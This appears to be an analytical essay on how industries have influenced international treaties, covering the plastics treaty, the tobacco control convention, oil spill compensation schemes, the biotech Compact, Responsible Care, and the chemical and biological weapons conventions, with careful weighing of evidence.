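The Geneva session ended without an agreement, and the chair resigned two months later. In February 2026, 156 countries met to choose a successor and spent hours trying to reach consensus. Kuwait, Iran and Russia asked for more time, which other delegations saw as a delaying tactic. Millard (2026) reported in *Chile's climate summit chief to lead plastic pollution treaty talks* that the meeting then voted and elected Cordano, a Chilean diplomat, over candidates from Senegal and Pakistan. Some campaigners hoped that states would now vote on the treaty itself, but Cordano has continued to seek consensus.

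He then moved the work into informal meetings of the heads of delegation. Observers could not attend the first one in person, in Nairobi from 30 June to 3 July, according to IPS (2026) and Renewable Matter. Greenpeace Thailand complained of the same restriction at the Bangkok meeting in September, according to Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026). The bureau, the delegates who help the chair run the talks, has defended the process as "member-driven", and Cordano proposed separate consultations with observer groups, according to The New Indian Express' *UN Plastics treaty talks regain momentum*.

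Meetings closed to observers exclude trade associations as well as environmental groups. A company employee on a national delegation may still get in, or at least hear from fellow delegates what happened. Closing meetings therefore makes a place on a delegation more valuable, and gives campaigners fewer ways to find out who has one.

By early December 2026, Cordano had added an article on scope to his "Aid to Negotiations", the informal text that delegates are likely to use at the next formal session. The article offers wording that could exclude from the treaty either the production of primary (newly made) plastics or only the level of that production. It would also state that the treaty does not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives". Almost all plastic comes from fossil fuels, but Cordano says in KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production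 limits* that plastic products are not derivatives in this sense. About 100 countries want the treaty to address production growth, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose production limits. Senegal's delegate argued that the 2022 mandate, which covers the full life cycle of plastics, defines the scope well enough.

These words are options, and states can still delete them. Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch*, which condemned the revised text, reports that the heads of delegation are due to meet again in January and that formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027. Cordano thinks a deal is possible at that session, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026).

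The new article would suit the plastics industry, but the evidence is too weak to link it to the 234 lobbyists in Geneva. The industry publicly opposes production caps, and its representatives certainly had contact with delegates. But the United States and Saudi Arabia also want production left out, and a state that depends on oil exports has its own reason to favour demand for plastic. The wording also appeared after months of meetings without observers. Companies may have persuaded some of these governments years ago, in their capitals, and a list of people in Geneva would not show that.

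The rise from 143 to 234 lobbyists has a similar weakness. The talks became more deadlocked as the count grew, but companies also have more reason to send lobbyists when negotiators are about to make an important decision. The disagreement over production is enough to explain the deadlock, because decisions required consensus.

### Three associations at the human rights talks

In June 2014, the UN Human Rights Council gave a working group a mandate to negotiate a treaty on business and human rights, and states had held ten sessions by the end of 2024. The CHREN Human Rights Clinic, at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg in Germany, found that three associations were the main voices of business in the talks: the International Organisation of Employers (IOE), the International Chamber of Commerce and the United States Council for International Business. The IOE alone claims to represent more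 than 50 million firms through its national member organisations. The clinic looked for public statements on the treaty from individual companies, and from business organisations in the Global South, and found none.

All three associations support the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and oppose the recent treaty drafts. They argue that the treaty would let governments pass their own duties to companies and would create legal uncertainty. It is unclear how many of their members agree. The IOE's secretariat writes its statements, and the clinic found no public sign of thorough consultation with members.

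Many large companies have taken a different position in Europe. In April 2024, over 100 companies and business networks, including Maersk, Danone, IKEA and H&M, supported an EU directive that requires large firms to look for human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. Other businesses fought parts of it, including French banks that did not want it to cover finance. The directive's supporters may not support a UN treaty, which could expose them to claims in more courts. But a delegate in Geneva who heard only the three associations would not learn that business was divided. Counting the industry representatives in the room would make the industry look marginal here, because a handful of people spoke for firms that had sent nobody.

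The draft's scope did move towards a business request. The IOE has said since the fourth session, in 2018, that the treaty should apply to all companies, not only transnational ones. By the seventh session, in 2021, the draft covered "all business activities", including transnational ones. But governments with many multinational companies had their own reason to want the same rules for foreign competitors' domestic firms. The IOE continued to oppose the treaty and warned that states could still use national law to exempt their state-owned enterprises.

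## How do voluntary programmes affect what a treaty covers?

Companies can also affect a treaty from outside the talks, by adopting a voluntary programme. The pre-emption model treated such a programme as a substitute for regulation. Real programmes have had, or aimed at, at least four different effects on treaties, and each needs its own evidence:

- Replacement: states drop a treaty, or never begin one, because the programme seems good enough. The best evidence would be a government that gives the programme as its reason for stopping.
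- Borrowing: negotiators copy the programme's terms into the treaty. The programme has to be older than the draft, and the two must share something more distinctive than a common phrase.
- Gap-filling: the programme applies while a treaty waits for ratifications, and gives way once the treaty is in force. Dates and the programme's own terms usually settle the matter.
- Omission: states adopt a treaty but leave out a subject because they think companies already deal with it. A provision would have to disappear from the draft, or never enter it, after delegates had pointed to the programme.

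Borrowing and omission change a treaty's scope directly. Gap-filling normally leaves the text unchanged, but it can make ratification less urgent for a government whose citizens already receive compensation from companies.

### A marketing code in place of the tobacco treaty

The World Health Organization opened formal negotiations on its Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in October 2000. By then, British American Tobacco, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco International had been working on an alternative for about a year. Their plan, Project Cerberus, ran from 1999 to 2001 and proposed a worldwide voluntary code that would focus attention on preventing smoking among young people. An independent body was supposed to audit the companies, as Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz found in *Project Cerberus* (2008). A systematic review, *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*,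 found that voluntary regulation was the substitute for marketing laws that tobacco companies most often offered governments. In Malaysia, for example, they responded to a proposed advertising ban by writing their own "Code for the Marketing of Cigarettes".

In September 2001 the three companies announced their International Tobacco Products Marketing Standards, having dropped the audit body. Manufacturers would judge for themselves where they could advertise without encouraging children to smoke, according to Marketing Week's *Government rebuffs tobacco ad standards*. A British Department of Health spokesman said that week that an earlier voluntary agreement had lapsed, and that a government with a manifesto promise to ban tobacco advertising was unlikely to accept another. On 1 November WHO urged governments to reject voluntary marketing codes. Its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland,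 said, "We have seen no evidence that tobacco companies are capable of self-regulation" (quoted in Myers 2001, *Campaign Joins World Health Organization in Exposing Tobacco Industry's 'International Marketing Standards'*).

States adopted the convention on 21 May 2003, and it took effect in February 2005. According to *New century*, it commits them to raise tobacco prices and taxes, require health warnings, make companies disclose what their products contain, and ban advertising, promotion and sponsorship. The companies' code had failed to replace the treaty, and negotiators had not borrowed from it. Advertising associations allied with BAT had objected that a comprehensive advertising ban would be unconstitutional, and Article 13 does let a state apply restrictions instead if its constitution rules out a ban. But governments bound by strong free-speech guarantees needed that exception regardless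 of the industry's objection.

The code dealt only with marketing, and mainly with its effect on children, so even perfect compliance would have done nothing about taxes, warnings or ingredients. Under the pre-emption model, it was far too lenient to make a campaign for the treaty pointless. It had no auditor, so outsiders had to rely on the word of companies that knew their own credibility was falling. Health groups around the world were also following the talks closely and had formed an alliance to lobby governments, as *Civil society and the negotiation of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Mamudu and Glantz, 2009) describes. The companies were also divided, with Philip Morris publicly presenting itself as broadly sympathetic to the treaty while its competitors firmly opposed it.

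Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, examined what the whole lobbying effort achieved. They reviewed more than 4,500 internal documents released through US lawsuits, judged 1,366 relevant, and based their account on 119. Promises of voluntary action seem to have helped companies appear as legitimate participants in some national debates, but the researchers found no indication in the documents that these promises substantively affected the international negotiations.

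Internal papers are unusually good evidence of what a company wanted. They are less reliable evidence of results, because the employees and consultants who wrote them had reason to report success. The selection is also uneven, since 84 of the 119 documents came from BAT.

### Lobbying governments worked better than the code

The companies seem to have got more from individual governments. A consultancy working for Philip Morris sorted states by whether they were leading the treaty effort, supporting it, undecided, or likely to block or weaken it. Companies then concentrated on receptive states. BAT's papers repeatedly name Germany, Spain, Turkey and Russia as key countries.

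The final text matches the companies' wishes most closely on trade. Mamudu (2009) reports in *Tobacco Industry Activities to influence the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* that they first supported a provision against using tobacco measures for arbitrary discrimination in international trade. After negotiators deleted it, the companies worked to keep any explicit trade clause out of the treaty. Russia and Turkey rejected proposals to give the convention precedence over trade agreements, and the adopted text has no such clause, so a subject did drop out. The documents record both what the companies wanted and whom they lobbied. But a state that grows tobacco, or that depends on trade rules in other sectors, has its own reason to oppose such a clause. Any influence the companies had here came from legal arguments about trade, not from a voluntary code.

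The tobacco companies also encouraged economic, trade and justice ministries to join their governments' work on the treaty, hoping these ministries would see voluntary agreements as a workable alternative. The companies thought this had succeeded in Britain, Germany and Japan. At the first two negotiating sessions, Japan's delegation came mainly from the health ministry and included nobody from the finance ministry. By the sixth session it had 20 members, with as many from finance as from health, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china*. The finance ministry has influence over Japan Tobacco's policies, and a 1984 law makes the sound growth of the country's tobacco industry an official aim.

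This is evidence of access, but it is difficult to infer more from it. When a government owns part of a tobacco company and relies on its revenue, their interests are nearly the same, so a concession to Japan in the text would not show whether the state or the company had caused it. The better-documented benefit to Japan Tobacco came after adoption. Japan ratified the convention in June 2004 but by 2020 had not carried out any of the treaty's policies at the highest level, although Article 5.3 obliges parties to protect these policies from the industry's interests. *Survey Methods of the 2018 International Tobacco Control (ITC) Japan Survey* gives the state's 30% stake in Japan Tobacco as the likely reason.

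Domestic tobacco companies may have kept Argentina out of the convention, although Project Cerberus had failed to keep countries out worldwide. According to Weishaar and colleagues, the companies lobbied the Argentine authorities, who then passed two resolutions to ensure that the country could not join any treaty regulating local tobacco production and consumption. Argentina signed the convention in September 2003 but had not ratified it when they published their study in 2012.

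### Oil companies and shipowners paid before the conventions applied

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* hit a reef off south-west England and released 117,000 tonnes of crude oil. No international convention covered compensation for such spills, and in many countries a victim had to prove the shipowner was at fault. Governments began negotiating a treaty through what is now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency.

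On 6 October 1969, tanker owners launched a voluntary alternative to a treaty, the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP). Under it, an owner whose ship spilled oil would clean it up or compensate the governments that did so. The next month, states adopted the Civil Liability Convention, which made shipowners pay for pollution damage up to a limit based on the size of the ship.

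The conference had also considered whether the owners of the oil should share the cost. IMO's *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund for Compensation* explains that the conference discussed a compromise in which cargo interests would pay into a fund, partly to reduce the burden on shipowners. This became the Fund Convention of December 1971. The oil industry set up a voluntary counterpart, the Contract Regarding an Interim Supplement to Tanker Liability for Oil Pollution (CRISTAL), to supplement what tanker owners paid. The word "interim" indicates that it was meant to be temporary.

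The two treaties could not help victims until enough states had ratified them. The Civil Liability Convention entered into force in 1975 and the Fund Convention in 1978 (Jacobsson, 2006, *Compensation Regime Developments*). *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977) reports that by 1977 TOVALOP covered 98% of the tanker fleet of the "Free World", and that the Civil Liability Convention had replaced it in the 32 countries that had ratified. TOVALOP and CRISTAL both ended in February 1997, when enough states had joined the conventions to make the two schemes largely unnecessary.

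This voluntary programme clearly filled a gap until the treaty applied. Nearly the whole industry took part, and the treaty replaced the voluntary cover in each country as it took effect there. The tobacco code had no provision for a treaty to replace it, because it was meant to make one unnecessary.

It is harder to say whether negotiators also borrowed from TOVALOP. Marchand (2017), in *The International Law Regarding Ship-Source Pollution Liability and Compensation*, credits it with introducing strict liability, the rule that a shipowner has to pay even if it did nothing wrong. The same rule is central to the conventions. But states were already discussing the conventions when the owners wrote their agreement, so either side could have taken the idea from the other. With CRISTAL, the industry more clearly followed the states. Before the Fund Convention took effect, the company that ran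 CRISTAL agreed to amend the contract so that its compensation would closely resemble the treaty's.

The schemes may also have slowed ratification. They lasted 27 years, longer than their founders had expected. Yet 32 states had ratified the Civil Liability Convention by 1977, when TOVALOP already covered almost every Western tanker. Any delay the schemes caused would be hard to distinguish from the time national parliaments ordinarily take to ratify a treaty.

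Much of this history comes from bodies with a stake in it. Marchand worked for the federation that administered TOVALOP, and IOPC Funds (2018), which represents the compensation funds created by the treaties, also stresses cooperation between industry and governments. Shipowners also benefited from the treaties, accepting strict liability in return for a financial limit that courts could set aside only in narrow circumstances and one set of rules in many countries.

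Shipowners' insurers used voluntary agreements again after the *Erika* spill of 1999 and the *Prestige* spill of 2002, when governments reviewed the compensation system. In 2003 states created a Supplementary Fund for the largest claims. The International Group of P&I Clubs, an association of mutual insurers, then set up two schemes, STOPIA 2006 and TOPIA 2006. STOPIA raises the amount that owners of small tankers pay, and TOPIA repays half of what the Supplementary Fund spends on a spill.

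These schemes moved costs from oil importers to shipowners without changing the conventions. They could therefore be an example of omission, if states would otherwise have written the higher payments into them. The sequence of events is consistent with this but cannot prove it. A contract is less secure than a treaty duty, because the companies that made it can agree to end it.

### Six biotechnology companies offered a contract

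Liability was one of the questions that states could not settle in the Cartagena Protocol. Some wanted rules on civil liability, under which victims could sue for damage. Others, mainly developed countries, thought the subject too complicated for the time available. Article 27 therefore required the parties to start a separate process on liability.

While that process was under way, BASF, Bayer CropScience, Dow AgroSciences, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta proposed the Compact, a contract under which a state could claim against a member company if one of its living modified organisms (live genetically modified plants, animals or microbes) damaged biological diversity. Disputes would go to binding arbitration. The companies had been presenting the idea to governments since 2008, and the Compact was in force by mid-September 2010, according to ISAAA's *Plant Science Industries Establishes the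 Compact* (2010).

On 15 October 2010, in Nagoya, the parties adopted the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol anyway. It covers living modified organisms that originate in a movement between countries. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *About the Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* explains that the treaty defines damage as a significant adverse effect on the conservation and sustainable use of biological diversity that can be measured or otherwise observed. Under the treaty's "administrative approach", a national authority can require the responsible operator to take measures in response to damage.

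If the Compact was meant to replace the treaty, it failed. EcoNexus' *Biotech Companies COMPACTing their responsibilties*, a critical account, reports that the parties decided against the Compact and continued to negotiate. Four years after first presenting it, the six companies were still promoting it to governments, but they now said they had never wanted to obstruct the treaty and were only giving countries another option. EcoNexus also objects that the Compact defines damage too narrowly.

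The Compact's small membership was a more basic weakness. TOVALOP covered nearly every Western tanker, so a government could expect payment whichever ship had leaked. The Compact bound only its members, so a state harmed by a non-member's organism, whether from a company or a public laboratory, would have had no claim under it. The lack of support from other businesses, which Orsini identified as a cause of the proposal's failure, therefore also limited which victims could have claimed.

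*The Compact* (2010) and the *Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* (United Nations, 2010) use similar wording. The Compact's subtitle calls it a mechanism "for response in the event of damage to biological diversity", and the protocol's preamble refers to "response measures where there is damage". The similar wording could have come from the treaty, because this version of the Compact is an amended text dated 19 November 2010, five weeks after states adopted the protocol. Checking whether negotiators borrowed from the companies would require comparing the companies' 2008 proposal with negotiating drafts from before and after it. Orsini, as noted earlier, found no borrowing.

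The protocol did not enter into force until 5 March 2018, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity, so the Compact was on offer for more than seven years before the treaty applied. This resembles the situation before 1975, but the Compact filled the gap much less effectively because so few companies had signed it. The companies could also revise their contract quickly, and did so within about two months of its taking effect. That speed is useful when a rule proves impractical, but a government cannot rely on such a contract as it can on a treaty that needs the parties' consent to change.

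There is also little sign that the Compact led negotiators to leave anything out of the treaty. The administrative approach did not create a single international system of civil liability, which would have exposed companies to more lawsuits. But developed countries had resisted such a system before the Compact existed, so their opposition explains its absence at least as well as the Compact does.

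### Did Responsible Care reduce pollution?

If a voluntary programme persuades states to narrow a treaty, the effect depends on whether companies then behave better. The best-known test comes from the chemical industry, where the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a voluntary programme called Responsible Care in 1989, two years after endorsing the chemical weapons convention. Public opinion of the industry had been falling, especially after the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

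Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For instance, a company had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but could choose the size of the reduction. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outside party had to check the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

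King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They matched employment data with the Toxics Release Inventory, a US government database of emissions that factories must report by law. The sample contained 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Since members tended to be large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

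Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals according to the size of spill that requires an emergency report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much each plant would normally emit in a given year, based on its size and branch of the industry. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions. This allowed fair comparisons between small and large plants, and between makers of industrial gases and makers of synthetic fibres.

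They found that companies with higher emissions than similar firms were more likely to be members. This alone does not discredit the programme, since dirtier companies also have the most to learn from it. But members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at roughly their earlier rate.

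King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that Responsible Care made members worse. When they compared each company with itself over time, to allow for lasting differences between firms that the data could not capture, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. This is not a strong test, because it relies only on companies that joined or left the programme between 1990 and 1996, but it gave no sign of a benefit either. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others at the start, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990 than they were. In that case, some of their slower progress might only mean that they had less left to clean up. The study measured emissions, so it could also have missed progress on accidents or worker safety.

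Alternatively, Responsible Care may have reduced pollution mainly among companies that had not joined, by drawing public attention to them and so putting them under pressure to clean up. A programme could then reduce an industry's pollution even though its own members showed no special improvement. The faster progress of non-members after 1990 fits this explanation, but it would also fit any other pressure that fell mainly on them.

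King and Lenox emphasised the lack of penalties. A company could join, gain respectability and do little, because outsiders could not easily tell it from a serious participant. They contrasted this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which had far fewer companies to supervise and had the backing of a government regulator. The institute twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier.

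The association later strengthened the programme. An industry representative responded to the findings by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new, mandatory security programme included third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King's later research was more favourable. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he described a study with Lenox and Ann Terlaak which found that participants had become more likely to use environmental management systems, which were reducing the generation of toxic chemicals.

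The earlier and later findings can both be correct, because the programme had changed and the later study looked at management systems and the creation of toxic waste, whereas the first had measured emissions. King also reported that Responsible Care had raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the dangers of chemical production. Companies could benefit from this even in years when members improved more slowly than their competitors.

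Governments, too, can approve a programme before they know how well it works. The industry representative who answered King and Lenox pointed out that the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg had formally recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. The summit's documents were not binding, but diplomats often reuse such language in later texts. King and Lenox's study, the first large one of the programme's effect on emissions, had appeared only two years before the summit and more than a decade after the programme began. They could carry it out because US law already required factories to report what they released, and they noted that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

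## When has industry support made a treaty stronger?

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which ran Responsible Care, helped design the inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty had to cover the association's members. Walker (2024), a longtime British official, explains in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* that destroying weapons would have achieved little if nobody checked the civilian plants that still held the ingredients. For example, thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, can be turned into mustard gas in a single reaction.

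### From poison gas to plant inspections

Part of the American chemical industry made poison gas during the First World War and then lobbied the Senate against the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, traces the industry's later change of attitude to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their image.

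The association began to support a global ban in 1978, nine years before its board formally committed it to work for the treaty. The study gives three reasons. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They expected to do better by helping to shape the treaty than by waiting for one they disliked. They also saw that supporting a ban would help their image and that opposing one would seriously damage it. The association set up a working group of senior executives from ten large companies, who met US officials regularly to discuss the unsettled parts of the text.

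In September 1989 the Australian government hosted a conference in Canberra on banning chemical weapons. About 400 delegates from more than 60 countries attended, along with representatives of some 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe jointly promised to work with governments towards a ban. The conference also led to an industry forum, which was more useful to the negotiators. It met regularly in Geneva, gave them practical advice, and could comment on inspection procedures while states were still writing them.

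During the talks, the United States and many other countries also tested the procedures through trial inspections at working plants. In a trial inspection, a team follows the draft rules, and the host sees what inspectors could learn about its legal products and whether covering a piece of equipment would keep that hidden. Both sides could then argue from evidence rather than predictions. A company worried about its trade secrets could point to the exact step at which an inspector might discover one.

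In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts asked negotiators to open more of their industry to inspection. The draft treaty concentrated on plants, mostly in Western countries, that made known dual-use chemicals. The associations proposed that every plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients be subject to random inspection, provided that the procedures protected legitimate business. This would spread the burden more evenly among countries, and so among competitors, and make it harder for a government to hide weapons production in an ordinary chemical plant.

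The negotiators then expanded the inspections considerably, though less than the companies had suggested. The US government at first liked the proposal but grew worried about sensitive military sites that made or stored the same chemicals, and its negotiators narrowed the definition of the plants covered. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition, to protect their young chemical industries.

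This is among the better-supported claims of industry influence on a treaty. The request is dated and reached the negotiators, and the text then moved in the direction the companies wanted. The narrowing came from governments, so the companies were not simply repeating their home state's position. But states had their own reason to want wider inspections. Iraq had used chemical weapons on a large scale against Iran, and the Gulf War of 1991 had just reminded Western governments of the danger. The companies' support probably made the expansion easier to accept, but it is less certain that the expansion would have failed without them.

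The congressional study may also overstate the industry's contribution, because some of its advisers and reviewers had an interest in its conclusion. Will Carpenter, who chaired the association's working group and credited it with bringing the diplomats "to reality", sat on the study's advisory panel. Employees of DuPont, Dow and the association were among the outside reviewers.

### What the companies received in return

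The most important protection was managed access, under which an inspected site can negotiate where inspectors go and what they see. During a challenge inspection, which one state requests because it suspects another of cheating, a company can cover sensitive equipment and restrict sampling, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way. *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Standfield, 2021) attributes managed access and the treaty's Confidentiality Annex to industry's concerns. Under the annex, a site must provide only the minimum information needed to show compliance. The inspectorate must keep confidential papers locked up and show them only to staff who need them, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law firm's advisory on FindLaw.

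The treaty also exempts small producers from some reporting and inspection. Schedule 1 covers the most dangerous chemicals, but a laboratory making less than 100 grams of one a year for medical research does not have to report it. Schedule 3 chemicals have large commercial uses, and a plant making one has to report it only if it produces at least 30 tonnes a year. It is subject to routine inspection only from 200 tonnes. Beyond the three schedules, the treaty covers a broad category of other organic chemicals, but it exempts plants that make only pure hydrocarbons, such as oil refineries.

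The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits how many Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites inspectors can visit in one country each year. The limit is three plus 5% of the sites the country has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites can therefore receive up to eight inspections a year, while a country with 340 or more can receive no more than 20. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that about 1,000 American plants made reportable amounts of Schedule 3 chemicals and at least 10,000 made reportable amounts of other organic chemicals. If all of them were open to inspection, each plant's annual chance of a visit would be at most about 1 in 550. In the country with 100 sites, it could be as high as 1 in 12.

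These provisions weakened the inspections somewhat, since a cheat can also use managed access to hide things. But without them the treaty might have had far fewer inspections of private companies, or none. The study concluded that companies could manage the risk of industrial espionage with careful preparation, and that inspections might add only slightly to that risk because there are many other ways to steal trade secrets.

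The costs were fairly low for large companies, which already had staff to handle official reporting. At one manufacturer with about 50,000 employees, about 1,700 people spent most of their time on environmental and statistical data for federal and state regulators. Smaller firms faced a proportionately heavier burden, and many did not know about it. When the US government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on the treaty in early 1993, only 110 took part. Industry support therefore came mainly from large companies that had followed the talks for years.

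### How much did reputation matter?

Karen Winzoski's article "Opting Out of the Iron Triangle", in the Nonproliferation Review (2011), argues that chemical companies reversed their position largely to repair a public image that Agent Orange and other scandals had ruined. Part of her evidence comes from the 1980s, when the US Army wanted to build "binary" weapons, which keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until the shell is in flight. According to HuffPost UK's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?*, which summarises her research, every large chemical company that the Pentagon approached about making the ingredients refused. In early 1990 the Army ran out of thionyl chloride, an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin, and the two companies it asked for more also refused. That May, in talks with the Soviet Union, the Bush administration offered to halt binary production.

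Companies had good reason to worry about their image. Students had made recruiters from Dow, a maker of napalm, unwelcome on campus in the late 1960s, and in 1984 seven firms agreed to pay $180 million to soldiers exposed to Agent Orange and their survivors. But the Army's business was also too small to be worth much trouble, so even a company with an excellent reputation might have declined it. The binary offer, much of it for government-run plants, came to about $124.5 million, or about 0.04% of the roughly $295 billion the chemical industry was worth in 1989.

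The order of events narrows the possible explanations. The association began to support a ban in 1978, six years before both the Agent Orange settlement and the Bhopal disaster, so neither can explain its original decision, though the campus protests and the public outcry over Vietnam can. Bhopal and the industry's falling popularity in the 1980s fit its later move from general support to a formal commitment and a working group.

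Reputation explains least about what the companies asked for. A firm that only wanted good publicity could have praised the treaty and left the details to others. The companies spent years on inspection procedures and asked for wider coverage, which also put their foreign competitors under the same rules. Trade became another motive once the text was settled, because the treaty restricts sales of some chemicals to countries outside it. The industry had about $60 billion in export sales by the time of the US ratification debate, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed ratification, suggested that the association was looking forward to selling more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran.

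Winzoski partly allows for this, since she expects companies to accept costly rules if a better image also brings higher profits in the long run. That makes her argument more plausible but harder to test, because almost any commercial benefit would fit it. The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that companies avoided open opposition because it would have harmed their reputations too much. They then actively supported the treaty because they had no weapons business to protect and could still improve the terms.

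The companies' refusals made it harder to continue the chemical weapons programme, without any company lobbying a negotiator. But the claim that they forced President Bush to give up chemical weapons goes too far. The Pentagon could have used an existing law to compel production, and it did not try to buy thionyl chloride abroad. Relations with the Soviet Union were also improving quickly.

### Why drug companies resisted biological inspections

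The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but does not provide for inspections. In 1995, states began negotiating a protocol to add them. The protocol had three main parts: annual declarations of facilities that could serve both peaceful and military purposes, challenge investigations of suspected violations, and "non-challenge" visits to declared sites where no one had alleged a violation.

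American drug companies supported parts of the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. In August 2000, members of their trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), wrote a joint paper with the Federation of American Scientists, which wanted a strong protocol. The paper, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier et al., 2000), reports that both organisations supported declarations and challenge investigations but disagreed about non-challenge visits. The scientists considered these visits essential, while the companies thought the benefit too small to justify the risk to confidential information and to a plant's reputation.

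The companies' concerns about theft and reputation both had some basis. A single strain of bacteria can represent a large part of a company's investment, and a thief who obtains a few living cells can grow more, whereas an inspector who sees a chemical reactor still has to work out how to copy the process. And if international weapons inspectors visit a vaccine factory, customers may wonder why, even if the organisers chose it at random. Companies had also become more wary of foreign inspectors after a Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana in February 1994, which the State Department organised as part of an exchange of inspections with Russia and handled poorly.

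Challenge investigations raised a dispute over whether the accuser or the accused should have to win a vote. Under a "green light" rule, an investigation would need the support of three quarters of an executive council. Under a "red light" rule, it would go ahead unless three quarters voted to stop it. On a council of 40, the accuser would need 30 votes under the first rule but only 11 under the second. The green light rule gives much better protection to companies facing frivolous accusations, but also to guilty governments.

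Klotz and colleagues agreed on several safeguards for American law. Site managers, not officials, would decide what inspectors could see at private plants. Companies would help to prepare declarations about their own facilities and could comment on proposed inspectors. The scientists' support for these safeguards suggests that the two sides could have settled much of their disagreement through national legislation while keeping visits in the protocol.

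The chair of the talks, Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text in March 2001 that already met many of the companies' concerns. It exempted most pharmaceutical facilities from declaration, let the host country control access, and banned sampling during non-challenge visits. Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction*, argues that the text was less intrusive than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covered many of the same plants. She also reports that other countries had carried out 12 trial visits and concluded each time that confidential information could be protected. Rosenberg was not neutral, since she chaired the scientists' working group on the subject and had helped to write the joint paper, but the contents of Tóth's draft support her argument that it was less intrusive.

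### Was trade secrecy the real reason for the rejection?

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the head of the American delegation, told the talks that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. One of his objections concerned confidential business information. In his statement, published in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), he said the layout of a production line could reveal what made a company efficient, and its total capacity could reveal the size of the company's market. He added that competitors might make false accusations that would cost a company money even after it had disproved them.

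Most of Mahley's objections to the protocol concerned the US government's interests. He argued that the chemical weapons treaty was the wrong model, because relatively few plants make the key ingredients of chemical weapons and they are easy to recognise. By contrast, thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites had some potential relevance to biological weapons, and their number and locations kept changing. Inspectors, he said, would visit a random sample of an almost random selection of sites, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. The United States also had the largest declared programme of defence against biological weapons, and Mahley feared that the protocol would expose parts of it. He also objected that some provisions would prevent the Senate from ratifying the protocol, and that some governments wanted to use it to weaken export controls.

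At a press conference the same day, he denied that the drug industry's lobbying had led to the decision, according to International Information Programs' *Transcript* (2001). An official in his position would probably have denied it even if it were true. His testimony to Congress in September 2000 is better evidence. He said then that experience under the chemical weapons treaty showed that inspections could protect confidential information, and that the effect on American facilities "should be manageable". Over the next ten months, a new administration took office and reviewed the policy, but the companies' trade secrets did not become more vulnerable.

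The defence programme better explains the rejection. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, cited American unwillingness to open questionable activities to international scrutiny as an additional reason for it. Much the same problem had arisen in the chemical weapons talks, where American negotiators often spoke of companies' trade secrets although protecting military secrets was the greater difficulty. Rosenberg alleges that officials encouraged the drug companies' complaints and used them to conceal the government's own concerns. This would be hard to prove, but it is a good reason to be cautious about treating a government's references to industry as evidence of industry influence.

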